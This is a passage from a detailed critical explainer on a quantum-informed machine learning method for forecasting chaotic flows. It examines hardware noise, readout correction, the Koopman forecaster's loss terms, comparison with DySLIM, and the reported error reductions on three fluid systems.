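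Sirius would do even worse in practice because of how its qubits are connected. They are arranged in a star around a shared central element, so two qubits can interact only after an extra operation moves the state of one of them to the centre. Each move there and back adds errors, with a median fidelity of 98.96 percent. Wang and colleagues cite the limited connections and the low fidelity as reasons for the poor results.

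When the researchers switched to Garnet, they also reduced the number of histogram bins from 1,024 to 256. The average bin then holds about 78 shots instead of 20, which halves the random error. Because they made both changes together, the better result doesn't show how much the chip itself contributed.

The coarser bins are also hard to reconcile with the supplement's later remark that high-resolution distributions withstood circuit noise better, while low-resolution ones tended to collapse. The name of the hardware Q-Prior file also contains 32,768, which fits 15 qubits rather than ten. The researchers may have stretched the hardware histogram to the length of the emulated one, but its final resolution is unclear from the published descriptions.

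Noise also limits how far the method can scale on current chips. By the supplement's estimate, a weather grid of 1,024 × 1,024 points would need 30 to 50 qubits, 50 to 100 layers and a two-qubit fidelity above 99.9 percent. At exactly 99.9 percent, a line of 30 qubits with 50 layers would run all its CZ gates without an error in 23 percent of shots. With 50 qubits and 100 layers, that would fall below 1 percent. But according to the main text, near-term machines should use fewer than 20 layers.

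### Correcting the measurements

Even if every gate works, the chip can misread a qubit. If it reads each qubit correctly 97 percent of the time, it reads all ten correctly in only 74 percent of shots. The researchers correct for this with M3 (matrix-free measurement mitigation), which measures how often the chip reads a 0 as a 1 or a 1 as a 0, then adjusts the counts.

For one qubit, the correction is simple. If the true probability of 1 is 0.2, a chip with a 3 percent error in both directions outputs 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.218. Given the error rate, the true value can be recovered as (0.218 − 0.03)/0.94 = 0.2. For ten qubits, a complete table of confusions has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or about a million, and for 15 qubits it has about a billion. M3 avoids building and inverting this table. It corrects only measurement errors, so gate errors remain.

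Adam and COBYLA, which uses only the values of the loss, both converged poorly on the hardware and gave noisy distributions. L-BFGS worked better, which is somewhat surprising because it estimates how the slope of the loss changes, and noise makes those changes hard to measure. However, the supplement's comparison combines L-BFGS with M3 readout correction, so the improvement may come partly from the correction.

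Finally, the researchers averaged the histograms over repeated trials and discarded batches in which too many outcomes were all zeros or all ones. They attribute these batches to temporary faults, such as loss of coherence or drift in the chip's controls. Excess zeros are a plausible sign of a fault, since qubits naturally decay from 1 to 0. But all zeros is also the label of the lowest bin in a velocity histogram, and fluid near a channel wall moves slowly, so a strict filter could remove valid data. The supplement doesn't give the threshold or the number of discarded batches.

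### Did the hardware version work as well?

The researchers trained the channel-flow forecaster without a Q-Prior, with the emulated one and with the one from Garnet. In the main text, they compare the average velocity, energy spectrum, turbulent kinetic energy and velocity profile of the three versions, and report similar results for both Q-Priors. Two further comparisons in the supplement do separate the emulated version from the hardware one, but they favour different versions:

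| Forecaster | Distribution of velocities | Error across the channel slice |
|---|---|---|
| No Q-Prior | Peak has the wrong position and height | Peaks above 10% |
| Emulated Q-Prior | Almost matches the simulation data | Mostly below 4% |
| Garnet Q-Prior | Peak is too low and slightly shifted | Lower and smoother than with the emulated Q-Prior |

Noise should lower the peak, because random errors move probability from common outcomes to rare ones. Suppose 55 percent of shots are free of errors and the rest are spread evenly over 1,024 bins. A bin that would have a probability of 2 percent without errors then gets about 1.1 percent. Training on the chip itself can offset some of this loss, because the optimiser uses the noisy output and can adjust the angles to bring it closer to the target.

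The lower spatial error is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of "enhanced generalization and stability", but the two Q-Priors differed in size as well as noise. The emulated circuit had 15 qubits and the hardware circuit had ten, and their histograms probably had different resolutions. The error maps also don't show how much the error varies between training runs, so the difference could be chance. A better match to the distribution doesn't guarantee a lower error at each point, either. In the logistic map, for example, the constant forecast had a lower squared error than an exact copy of the system.

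Running the same circuit on both the emulator and the chip would isolate the effect of noise. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues did this with a ten-qubit, five-layer circuit trained on weather data. They tested how well it reproduced the correlation between atmospheric pressure patterns at two locations. The correlation was 0.963 in noiseless simulation, matching the data, but 0.66 ± 0.088 on Garnet.

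The chip therefore lost almost a third of the correlation. Gate errors alone could explain this loss. With nine CZ gates per layer, the rough estimate above gives 69 percent error-free shots for five layers, and 69 percent of 0.963 is 0.66. The exact agreement is partly luck, since the estimate ignores readout errors and assumes that a faulty shot contains no correlation. The researchers used simulated circuits for the weather forecasts in the follow-up.

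## How does the learned distribution steer the classical forecaster?

The Q-Prior affects the forecasts only through the loss function of the Koopman forecaster, the classical network that predicts each snapshot from the one before it. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce both the ordinary forecast error and the mismatch between the forecasts and the Q-Prior.

### A linear step for a nonlinear flow

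Koopman theory, which dates from 1931, describes a nonlinear system by following quantities that one can compute from its state, instead of the state itself. Let f be the rule that carries a state x to the next one, and let g be any such quantity, or "observable", for example the velocity at one point or the total energy. The Koopman operator K turns g into a new observable:

(Kg)(x) = g(f(x)).

Kg is the value g will have one step later. The operator K is linear even when f is not. For example, the next value of 2g + 3h is always twice the next value of g plus three times the next value of h.

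A system with two variables might change x to 0.9x and y to 0.5y + x² at each step. The x² term makes it nonlinear. If x² is added as a third quantity, which changes to 0.81x² at each step, the next values of x, y and x² are all weighted sums of the current ones, so a 3 × 3 matrix advances the system exactly.

Chaotic systems don't reduce to a short list like this. In the logistic map, x becomes 4x − 4x², so the list must include x². The next value of x² involves x⁴, and after ten steps the formula for x contains x¹⁰²⁴. No finite list that includes x is complete, so a finite matrix can only approximate the map.

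Wang and colleagues use a neural network to find a list that works well enough. An encoder φ turns the velocity field u into a vector of "latent" numbers, a matrix K advances this vector by one step, and a decoder ψ turns the result back into a field:

û_{t+1} = ψ(K φ(u_t)).

The hat marks a prediction. For the two fluid flows, the encoder shrinks the field in stages:

| Stage | Channels | Grid | Numbers in total |
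|---|---|---|---|
| Input field | 1 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Embedding | 32 | 64 × 64 | 131,072 |
| First transformer block | 64 | 32 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Second transformer block | 128 | 8 × 8 | 8,192 |
| Third transformer block | 128 | 2 × 2 | 512 |

The decoder runs through similar stages in reverse. K, the matrix between the encoder and decoder, is 512 × 512. Its 262,144 entries are about 6 percent of the network's 4,534,872 parameters, so most of the learned parameters are in the encoder and decoder.

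The supplement lists two more layers that act on the same 512 numbers. It labels one of them "backward", presumably because it steps back in time, but none of the published loss formulas includes a backward prediction. The supplement also describes the input as a history of past states, while the main text describes one frame in and one frame out. The single input channel fits the main text's description.

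### The unitarity penalty

If K stretches some direction of the latent space by a factor of 1.01, applying it 1,000 times in a row stretches that direction by a factor of about 21,000. With a factor of 0.99, the direction shrinks to 0.00004 of its original size. To discourage both, Wang and colleagues add the penalty

‖KᵀK − I‖²,

where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and the bars mean that one squares every entry and adds them up. The penalty is zero when K only rotates or reflects vectors, which leaves their lengths unchanged. Such a matrix is unitary (for real numbers, the usual word is orthogonal).

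Theory supports this choice. When a system's states follow its invariant measure, a step of the dynamics doesn't change their distribution, so the average of g² is the same before and after the step for any observable g. The true Koopman operator therefore preserves the average size of every observable. The penalty encourages this property but doesn't enforce it. A direction with a growth factor of 1.01 adds only (1.01² − 1)², or about 0.0004, to the loss, so it may remain after training if it slightly improves predictions.

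A larger problem is that K is only part of each step. During a rollout, the network decodes every prediction into a velocity field and then encodes it again for the next step. Compressing 4,096 numbers into 512 and expanding them again could plausibly shrink the flow's fluctuations by 1 percent at each step. Even if K were perfectly unitary, the fluctuations would then fall to 37 percent of their original size after 100 steps and practically vanish after 1,000.

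The decoder is also nonlinear, so a constant length in latent space doesn't mean constant energy in the flow. If a decoder cubed each latent number, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1, would become fields with energies of 1 and 0.31 (taking energy as the sum of the squares). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preserving statistics in latent space doesn't guarantee the right statistics in physical space, and give this as the reason for adding the Q-Prior.

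A unitary K can't produce chaos by itself, because it keeps the distance between any two latent vectors constant, whereas small differences in a chaotic flow grow. Any chaos in the forecasts has to come from the encoder and decoder, which the penalty doesn't constrain.

### What the network minimises

The training algorithm in the Methods section takes pairs of consecutive snapshots and one Q-Prior. For each small batch of pairs, it does the following:

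1. Predict the next field from the true current field.
2. Work out the distribution of the predicted velocities.
3. Calculate the forecast error, the unitarity penalty and two measures of the distance between the predicted distribution and the Q-Prior.
4. Add these up and adjust the network's weights with Adam.

Wang and colleagues repeat this for 500 epochs, both with and without the Q-Prior. The full loss is

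L = ‖û_{t+1} − u_{t+1}‖² + ‖KᵀK − I‖² + λ_KL D_KL(q̂ ‖ p) + λ_MMD MMD²(q̂, p).

Here q̂ is the distribution of the predicted velocities, p is the Q-Prior, and the two λs are the weights on the statistical terms. MMD is the same distance the researchers use to train the circuit. The paper describes p in two ways, and the examples below use the more likely one, a histogram of single velocities.

The researchers call the first term the reconstruction loss, although it measures forecast error. It is the only term that compares a prediction with the true value at the same place and time. Without it, the network could satisfy the other terms by producing any field with suitable velocities.

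This formula doesn't require the latent numbers to evolve linearly. Enforcing that would take a further term comparing Kφ(u_t) with φ(u_{t+1}), or training on several consecutive applications of K. The loss depends on K only through one complete step and the unitarity penalty. A flexible enough encoder could therefore advance the flow in time itself and leave K as the identity matrix, which satisfies the penalty perfectly. The forecaster may then behave more like an ordinary image-to-image network with a narrow middle than like a Koopman model. The Q-Prior could still help, but it is doubtful that the Koopman structure keeps the rollout stable.

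### The KL divergence in four bins

The KL divergence between the predicted distribution q̂ and the Q-Prior p is

D_KL(q̂ ‖ p) = Σ q̂(x) ln [q̂(x) / p(x)],

where the sum runs over the bins. It is zero when the two distributions agree in every bin and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose the Q-Prior gives each of four velocity bins a probability of 0.25, but the predicted field has too many mid-range velocities, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.092 and each inner bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.188. The total over the four bins is 0.193 nats.

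If the network moves 1 percent of the values from an inner bin to an outer one, the divergence falls from 0.193 to 0.179. The KL term therefore favours making some of the predicted velocities more extreme. Which locations change depends on the forecast error, because the KL term is the same whichever ones move. Moving a value adds least to the forecast error when the value is already close to the edge of an outer bin, or when the true velocity is more extreme than predicted.

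The divergence takes the prediction first and the Q-Prior second, so each bin counts in proportion to how often the network predicts it. If a forecast completely misses tails that hold 2 percent of the true probability but otherwise has the right shape, the divergence is −ln 0.98, or 0.02 nats. With the Q-Prior first, it would be infinite. In the order used here, the divergence becomes infinite when the network makes the opposite mistake and predicts any velocity to which the Q-Prior assigns zero probability. A program would need some safeguard against this, such as a small minimum probability in every bin, but the paper doesn't mention one.

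### Why the KL term alone gave average fields

The researchers began with only the forecast error, the unitarity penalty and the KL term. According to the supplement, this combination captured the overall shape of the velocity distribution but often led to a "low-variance mean-field solution", a smooth field close to the average.

In the channel flow, this is probably because the average field already has a fairly realistic histogram. Fluid moves slowly near the walls and fast in the middle, and this difference remains after the turbulence is averaged out. If, for example, the average profile accounted for 80 percent of the velocity variance and both histograms were bell-shaped, removing all the turbulence would add only about 0.012 nats to the KL term. Such a small penalty would hardly offset squared error, which favours the average field whenever the next state is uncertain.

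Wang and colleagues responded by adding the MMD term. They describe MMD as matching higher-order statistics and KL as capturing low-order ones, but KL also depends on higher-order statistics. It is zero only if two distributions agree completely, and the same is true of MMD with a suitable kernel. Both terms compare the same two distributions, so MMD adds no information about the flow, but it changes how heavily the loss penalises each kind of mismatch. With a smooth kernel, MMD penalises near misses less than distant ones, while KL penalises both equally.

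For the channel flow, they added a peak term as well:

L_peak = |TopK(q̂) − TopK(p)|².

TopK selects the K bins with the highest probabilities. (This K is unrelated to the Koopman matrix.) When a forecast loses its fluctuations, its velocities concentrate in fewer bins and the peaks of its histogram become too tall. In the four-bin example, the two tallest bins have probabilities of 0.4 instead of 0.25, so with K = 2 the term equals 2 × 0.15² = 0.045. Reducing the term lowers those peaks, which spreads the velocities out again.

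If the formula compares only the heights of the tallest bins, however, it ignores their positions, so a histogram of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would match one of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 perfectly. The KL and MMD terms would still penalise the difference. The supplement gives no figures for the effect of each term, so it is unclear whether the MMD and peak terms helped because of what they measure or because they increased the total weight on the histogram.

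### What the published loss leaves open

The paper and its supplement give four versions of the total loss:

| Where it appears | Forecast error | Unitarity | KL | MMD | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods section and training algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supplement, section on the quantum circuit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supplement, initial version | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
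| Supplement, final version | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The supplement presents the last of these as the final training loss, with four components and no unitarity penalty. The omission may be an oversight, since the same section defines that penalty a few lines earlier. If the description is accurate, though, the best channel-flow forecasts came from a network with no constraint on its matrix K.

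Wang and colleagues also do not publish the weights, which they chose empirically. The weights matter because an averaged forecast can have the lowest squared error but the wrong histogram. Training tends to produce blurred forecasts if the weights are small, and realistic velocities in arbitrary places if they are very large.

Wang and colleagues also don't explain how they made the histogram differentiable. Gradient descent depends on how the loss changes when a predicted velocity changes slightly. In an ordinary histogram, a slight change usually leaves the velocity in the same bin, so the KL and peak terms don't change. Their gradients are then zero, and they have no effect on the network's weights. A common solution is to divide each value between neighbouring bins. With bin centres at 0.5 and 0.6, a velocity of 0.52 would count as 0.8 in the lower bin and 0.2 in the upper one, and a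 velocity of 0.53 as 0.7 and 0.3. Wang and colleagues describe their implementation as fully differentiable, so they presumably did something similar.

It is also unclear which Q-Prior each prediction is compared with. The storage calculation includes one circuit per snapshot for the channel, so the researchers could have compared each predicted frame with the circuit for that moment. This would add little, because the forecast error already compares the prediction with the snapshot itself. Wang and colleagues' training scripts each load only one prior file, which suggests a single target.

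A single target has a different drawback, because real frames differ from the long-run average. Suppose the share of high velocities alternates between 60 and 40 percent from frame to frame. The long-run share is 50 percent, so even a perfect forecast of either frame has a divergence of 0.02 nats from the target, and the penalty would discourage real variation between frames. Pooling all the predictions in a batch into one histogram would mostly avoid this. The paper doesn't make clear whether the algorithm does so, and it gives no batch size.

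Pooling would also reduce sampling noise. With 1,024 bins, one 64 × 64 frame has an average of four values per bin. Even if these were independent draws from the right distribution, the divergence would average about 0.125 nats, ten times the penalty for removing all the turbulence in the illustration above. With 32,768 bins, the number in the name of the channel-flow prior file, one frame could fill at most an eighth of them. Smoothing the histogram would help too, but the paper doesn't report the amount of smoothing either.

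### The same velocities in a different order

Randomly shuffling the pixels in a snapshot of the flow destroys the eddies and the slow layers near the walls, but it keeps every velocity and so leaves the histogram unchanged. If all 4,096 values are different, more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ fields share that histogram. The KL, MMD and peak terms have the same values for all of these fields, because each term depends on the field only through its histogram.

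The histogram fixes the average velocity and the total energy, since these depend only on the values, but it doesn't fix how the energy is divided among large and small scales. In a real flow, neighbouring points move at similar speeds and large scales hold most of the energy. Shuffling the values among the points keeps the same histogram but spreads the energy almost evenly over all scales. If the Q-Prior improves the energy spectrum, it must do so indirectly. For example, it may prevent the network from blurring the flow, while the network learns from the forecast error where the faster and slower regions belong.

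A single-site histogram leaves out how the flow at different points is coordinated. In the follow-up paper, Wang and colleagues calculated how closely the velocity directions at four points in the channel are coordinated, on a scale where 1 is perfect coordination, and got 0.882. When they scrambled the directions separately at each point, which preserved every single-site distribution, the value fell below 0.01.

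A histogram can't constrain the order of events in time, either. The Q-Prior can therefore discourage a forecast from settling into a smooth average, but it can't directly prevent it from freezing in a realistic state. Only the forecast error penalises a network for failing to move the flow forward. (If the Q-Prior is instead a map of speeds by location, shuffling the pixels would change it, but freezing the flow still might not.)

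### DySLIM, the classical precedent

Schiff, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *DySLIM*, had already trained forecasters without a quantum computer to preserve an invariant measure. Ideally, they would minimise the short-term forecast error while requiring the model's invariant measure to equal the true one. Nobody can enforce that condition exactly, so they replaced it with a penalty on the distance between the two measures. They point out that matching the measure isn't enough by itself, because a model that returns its input unchanged preserves every measure.

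To sample the model's own long-run distribution, Schiff and colleagues start it from real states, run it for several steps and collect the results. They then compare these with real states using MMD. Each sample is a complete field, and the kernel is a sum of terms of the form

σ² / (σ² + ‖u − v‖²),

where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between two fields and σ sets the scale. A shuffled field is far from every real one, so this penalty does respond to shuffling. They decided against the KL divergence because it ignores the distance between states and can be undefined when two distributions don't overlap. That is a serious problem for samples of whole fields, which practically never coincide, but a much smaller one for a histogram of single velocities.

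They tested the penalty on the Lorenz 63 system (a three-variable model of convection), the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow. Each Kolmogorov flow state had 4,096 values, as in QIML. Without the penalty, the models' forecasts of this flow quickly drifted toward the mean, much like the failed channel forecasts. The table gives the errors without and with the penalty, in units of 0.01. "Curriculum" training gradually lengthens the forecasts on which the model is trained. "Pushforward" training runs the model for several steps and scores only the last one.

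| Training method | Velocity distribution at each point | Energy at each scale | Correlation over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 16.2 → 5.55 | 2.77 → 1.84 | 5.39 → 2.45 |
| Curriculum | 9.66 → 4.76 | 5.35 → 1.64 | 3.50 → 2.83 |
| Pushforward | 4.64 → 4.51 | 3.19 → 2.46 | 3.68 → 0.72 |

All nine errors fell. Among the other measures, only one rose, a version of the energy error that gives more weight to the most energetic scales, which went from 0.44 to 0.85 for one-step training. The benefit depended on the training method. The penalty cut the error in the velocity distribution by two thirds for one-step training but hardly changed it for pushforward training, which already did well without it.

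Wang and colleagues criticise methods like DySLIM for estimating the invariant measure from trajectory samples, which they say can be computationally demanding and inaccurate, especially in high dimensions. Measurements by Schiff and colleagues give little support to the objection about computation. With batches of 128 fields, pushforward training on Kolmogorov flow took 146 hours with the penalty and 145 without it. The objection about accuracy has some basis, since Schiff and colleagues found that comparing the model's output with an unrelated set of real states became uninformative as the dimension grew. For Kolmogorov flow, they instead compared it with the true later states of the same trajectories. QIML avoids this problem by reducing each field to a much simpler distribution, but it also estimates that distribution from trajectory samples when it trains the circuit.

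In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues call training toward an invariant measure "established practice", citing DySLIM, and present the quantum source of the target as their addition. The original method differs in other ways too:

| | DySLIM | QIML |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | Real states in each batch | Stored output of the trained circuit |
| What the penalty compares | Complete fields | Probably single velocities |
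| When it compares them | After up to 10 steps of the model on Kolmogorov flow | After one step |
| Measure of distance | MMD | KL and MMD, plus the peak term for the channel |

Storing the target separately lets it summarise far more snapshots than fit in one batch. Training still needs the original data, because computing the forecast error requires pairs of real snapshots.

The number of steps may matter more. QIML's training algorithm always starts from a true snapshot, so its penalty applies to fields one step away from the real flow. If a model shrinks the fluctuations by 1 percent per step, the KL divergence for bell-shaped distributions is 0.0001 nats after one step and 0.0095 after ten, nearly 100 times as much. A one-step penalty can still correct a steady loss like this if its weight is large enough, but it can't penalize errors that appear only after the model has run on its own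 output.

Schiff and colleagues found one-step training too unstable for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, even with their penalty, so they reported only the curriculum and pushforward versions. Wang and colleagues report stable 500-step forecasts using one-step training on what they describe as the same dataset. The two groups use different networks, so this doesn't show that the Q-Prior caused the stability, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare QIML with DySLIM.

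For the weather forecasts in their follow-up, Wang and colleagues changed the loss to

L = L_rec + λ‖Σ̂_t − Σ_Q‖²,

where L_rec is the forecast error, Σ̂_t is the covariance of the forecast over a sliding window of the rollout, and Σ_Q is the covariance according to the Q-Prior. This brings the method closer to DySLIM, because the penalty now applies to the model's own rollout and depends on how values at different locations vary together.

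## How much did the forecasts improve?

To measure what the Q-Prior adds, Wang and colleagues trained the forecaster for each flow with and without the statistical terms in its loss. Both versions used the same network, data and number of epochs. For two of the three flows, the researchers report how much the Q-Prior reduced the mean squared error (MSE):

| Reduction in MSE | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Kolmogorov flow | Channel flow |
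|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted fields, first 100 steps | 17.25 ± 5.25% | 6.57 ± 3.68% | No figure |
| Part of the velocity range | Almost 100-fold (beyond ±4) | 10.39 ± 4.23% (within ±2) | No figure |
| Energy spectrum | 29.36 ± 9.01% | 14.16% | No figure |

The abstract gives improvements of "up to" 17.25 and 29.36 percent. Both figures are for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the simplest of the three systems, and the corresponding figures for Kolmogorov flow are less than half as large. The press release's figure of about 20 percent is probably the 17.25 percent rounded up. All the percentages come from forecasters trained with emulated circuits. For the channel flow, the only test with a quantum processor, the evidence is maps and curves rather than percentages.

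Because MSE squares each error, the typical (root-mean-square) error fell by less, about 9 percent for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky and 3 percent for Kolmogorov flow. If errors grow at the rate set by the Lyapunov time, a forecast with 9 percent less error takes about a tenth of a Lyapunov time longer to reach a given level of error.

The researchers don't define the ± ranges where they give these figures. If 3.68 is a standard error, the improvement for Kolmogorov flow is less than two standard errors from zero and could be due to chance. If it is the spread among many training runs or test trajectories, the average is more certain. The researchers also had fewer settings to tune in the version without the statistical terms, because it has no weights for those terms.

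### The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation

The equation describes how a quantity u, which the researchers treat as a velocity, changes along a line whose two ends join:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + ∂²u/∂x² + ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0.

The second-derivative term makes small ripples grow, and the fourth-derivative term damps them. A ripple with wavenumber k (2π divided by its wavelength) grows at the rate k² − k⁴. Ripples with wavelengths longer than about 6.3 units therefore grow, fastest at 8.9, and shorter ones shrink. The term u ∂u/∂x transfers energy from the growing ripples to the shrinking ones, which keeps u bounded. On a plot of position against time, the ripples form irregular stripes.

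Wang and colleagues used 1,200 simulated trajectories, each with 2,000 frames on a grid of 512 points, and ran their forecasts for 500 steps. Without the Q-Prior, the network reproduced the general pattern of stripes, but the stripes gradually drifted along the line. Adding the Q-Prior kept them closer to the true pattern.

A property of the equation may explain the drift. The true dynamics keep the average of u along the line constant, and adding a constant c to u makes the whole pattern travel at speed c. If a network let the average change by 0.01, its stripes would move one unit of length every 100 units of time. A histogram of velocities determines their average, so the Q-Prior could correct this error directly. The researchers don't report the average of u in their forecasts, so readers can't check this explanation.

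The forecasts without the Q-Prior were also too strong, with too many extreme values of u and too much energy at large scales. Excess strength can raise the MSE even when a forecast places the stripes equally well. Suppose the true field has variance σ², the forecast has variance s² and the same mean, and r is the correlation between them. Then

MSE = σ² + s² − 2rσs.

If chaos has removed all correlation between forecast and truth (r = 0) and the true variance is 1, a forecast with variance 1.5 has an MSE of 2.5. Lowering its variance to 1 reduces the MSE to 2, a 20 percent improvement, although the forecast is no better at predicting where the stripes are. The 17.25 percent covers only the first 100 steps, when some correlation probably remained, but the researchers don't give the system's Lyapunov time in steps. Some of the reported gain may simply come from forecasts having the right variance.

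It is also unclear which error fell by 17.25 percent. In the main text, Wang and colleagues define it as the error of the predicted fields, which compares values at the same place and time. In the abstract, they describe an improvement in "predictive distribution accuracy", which would compare histograms. The almost 100-fold drop in error for extreme values, where u is above 4 or below −4, fits a histogram error better. If it were a drop in field error, the network would have predicted the rarest peaks about ten times more closely, at the right places and times, but improved only modestly elsewhere.

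For a histogram, a much smaller improvement in the forecasts can produce the same drop in error. Suppose the true probability of extreme values is 0.10 percent, and the forecasts put it at 0.20 percent without the Q-Prior and 0.11 percent with it. The difference from the truth is then ten times smaller with the Q-Prior, and the squared error is 100 times smaller.

The MSE of an energy spectrum mostly reflects errors at the scales that hold the most energy. If the true energies are 100 at a large scale and 1 at a small scale, and a forecast is 10 percent too high at both, the squared errors are 100 and 0.01. The 29.36 percent figure therefore mainly describes large scales, unless the researchers compared logarithms of the energies, which they don't mention. In their plotted spectra, the forecasts with the Q-Prior also follow the true curve at small scales.

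The better histogram is weak evidence that the forecaster learned the dynamics, because the loss trains the network to match this kind of distribution. The energy spectrum and how the flow changes over time are better tests, because a single-site histogram determines neither.

One of the researchers' measures of change over time is the autocorrelation, which compares a series of values with a delayed copy of itself. For N values u₁, …, u_N at one location, with average ū, the autocorrelation at a delay of m steps is

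C(m) = Σ (uᵢ − ū)(uᵢ₊ₘ − ū) / Σ (uᵢ − ū)².

The numerator sums over the N − m available pairs, and the denominator over all N values. The repeating series 1, 3, 1, 3 and 1, 1, 3, 3 have the same histogram, but at a delay of one step, the autocorrelation is close to −1 for the first and close to 0 for the second. The forecasts with the Q-Prior matched the simulation's autocorrelation at short delays, while those without it lost their correlation too quickly.

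The researchers also plotted how often each combination of slope and curvature (the first and second derivatives of u) occurs. The forecasts with the Q-Prior closely resemble the simulation, but the plot omits the forecasts without it, so it doesn't show whether the Q-Prior improved them.

### Kolmogorov flow

The second system is a two-dimensional fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion:

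∂**u**/∂t + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇p + ν∇²**u** + **F**, with ∇·**u** = 0.

The terms on the right are the pressure gradient, viscous friction and an external force. The condition ∇·**u** = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. The force, **F** = (F₀ sin(ky), 0), pushes neighbouring bands of fluid in opposite directions. The Reynolds number measures how strongly the fluid's momentum outweighs viscosity. At a Reynolds number of 1,000, the bands break up into vortices but remain visible as stripes in the average flow.

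In their supplement, Wang and colleagues describe 40 simulated trajectories of 320 snapshots each on a 256 × 256 grid. The forecaster works on a 64 × 64 grid. Over a 20-step forecast, the versions with and without the Q-Prior start with the same vortices, but the vortices decay sooner without it.

The main forecasts run for 1,000 steps. The version with the Q-Prior recovers much of the pattern in the average flow, while the version without it gives a noisy average with broken stripes. The Q-Prior also brings the map of turbulent kinetic energy closer to the simulation's. As in the previous test, the forecasts without the Q-Prior contain too much energy, this time at large and intermediate scales.

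Both versions predict a velocity distribution with too few values near the central peak and too wide a spread, though the Q-Prior reduces the mismatch. Wang and colleagues report a larger reduction in MSE for velocities between −2 and 2 (10.39 percent) than overall (6.57 percent), so the error for the remaining velocities must have fallen less or increased. It must have increased if the central range accounted for more than 63 percent of the original squared error. The uncertainties are too large to tell whether it did, but these figures don't clearly support the researchers' description of a better match in both the peak and the tails.

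The 6.57 percent is a short-range improvement. At 500 steps per Lyapunov time, the first 100 steps cover only 0.2 Lyapunov times, over which chaos multiplies an error by 1.2, so most of the error would come from the network's own mistakes. With the figure caption's shorter Lyapunov time, the factor is 2.7. In either case, the long-range evidence is the average flow, the spectrum, the velocity distribution and the autocorrelation. The 14.16 percent for the spectrum may be part of it, but the researchers don't state how many steps that figure covers.

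To compare the autocorrelations, the researchers sampled 100 random locations. They summarise the mismatch as a relative error,

E_r = ‖C_true − C_pred‖ / ‖C_true‖,

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all delays. An E_r of 0.1 would mean that the predicted curve differs from the true one by 10 percent of the true curve's size. The error was lower with the Q-Prior throughout the forecast. This is more informative than the velocity distribution, because the loss contains no term for autocorrelation. However, the researchers show it for a single validation trajectory and give no overall percentage.

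The average flow over 1,000 steps is also a less demanding test of long-range behaviour than it appears. If these steps cover only two Lyapunov times, the forecast may visit few independent states, and its average would still depend partly on the starting state. A better average could then mean that the network followed this particular trajectory more closely.

### Turbulent channel flow

For the third test, Wang and colleagues simulated three-dimensional flow between two parallel walls. They used the lattice Boltzmann method, which follows groups of imaginary particles as they move between grid points and collide. The simulation resolves the large eddies and represents the effect of the smallest ones as extra viscosity. The researchers first stirred the fluid with a block in the channel, then removed the block, let the turbulence settle and saved slices halfway along the channel. They repeated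 the simulation three times and checked the average velocity and the size of the fluctuations against published simulations that resolve every scale.

The friction Reynolds number is 180 here, which means that half the channel's height is 180 viscous lengths. The viscous length is a measure of how far from a wall viscosity dominates. When the researchers reduced each slice to 64 × 64 points, neighbouring points were about 5.6 viscous lengths apart. Fluctuations along the channel are strongest about 15 viscous lengths from a wall, so the peak lies within the first three grid points.

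Unlike the states of the first two systems, a slice doesn't determine the next frame, because that frame contains fluid that has since flowed in from upstream.

The researchers ran the forecasts for 1,000 steps and compared the velocity averaged over time, the energy spectrum, the turbulent kinetic energy (TKE) and the velocity profile between the walls. The TKE shows the clearest difference. For one velocity component, it is half the average squared departure from the time average at a point:

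TKE = ½ ⟨(u − ū)²⟩.

A velocity that alternates between 1 and 3 has the same average as a constant velocity of 2, but its TKE is ½ instead of 0. Without the Q-Prior, the TKE was close to zero over the whole slice, so the forecast was almost static and would be useless as turbulent inflow for another simulation. With the Q-Prior, the TKE map regained its structure, including the high values near the walls.

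The version without the Q-Prior also produced an average velocity map with small-scale noise that the true average lacks. Such noise is expected from a frozen forecast, because averaging 1,000 nearly identical frames leaves the irregularities of a single frame visible. In a real flow, passing eddies largely cancel out in a long average. The energy spectrum without the Q-Prior differed from the simulation's mainly at small scales, while the spectra with the Q-Prior were closer to it at all scales.

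All versions matched the velocity profile. The researchers measured distance from the wall in viscous lengths and divided the average velocity by a reference speed derived from wall friction. Outside the layer nearest the wall, this scaled velocity should follow the log law, rising by about 1.7 each time the distance doubles. The profile depends only on averages, so even an almost static forecast can reproduce it. The match shows that the network without the Q-Prior learned the average flow but not the turbulence around it.

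The Q-Prior corrected a lack of fluctuations in the channel flow and reduced an excess of energy in the first two systems. A target distribution can do both because the loss penalises a histogram that is too narrow as well as one that is too wide. The channel result looks so much stronger partly because, in the other two tests, the network without the Q-Prior still produced a changing flow, so the Q-Prior could only make its statistics more accurate.

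The researchers write that the classical version consistently failed, but they don't report how many times they trained it or how often the forecast froze. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues again show the forecast collapsing to a "near-laminar" state (a smooth flow with almost no turbulence) without a Q-Prior, and the structure near the walls returning when a Q-Prior is added. However, they reused the first paper's snapshots of the classical forecast, so these don't show that a newly trained network fails the same way.

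### Comparing 1,000 steps with shorter simulations

A 1,000-step forecast is longer than the simulated sequences that Wang and colleagues describe for Kolmogorov flow and the channel. They set aside a tenth of the data for testing but don't always say whether they held out whole trajectories or the last part of each one, so the test sequences may be shorter still.

| Flow | Snapshots per sequence | Last tenth of a sequence | Forecast steps |
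|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 2,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 320 | 32 | 1,000 |
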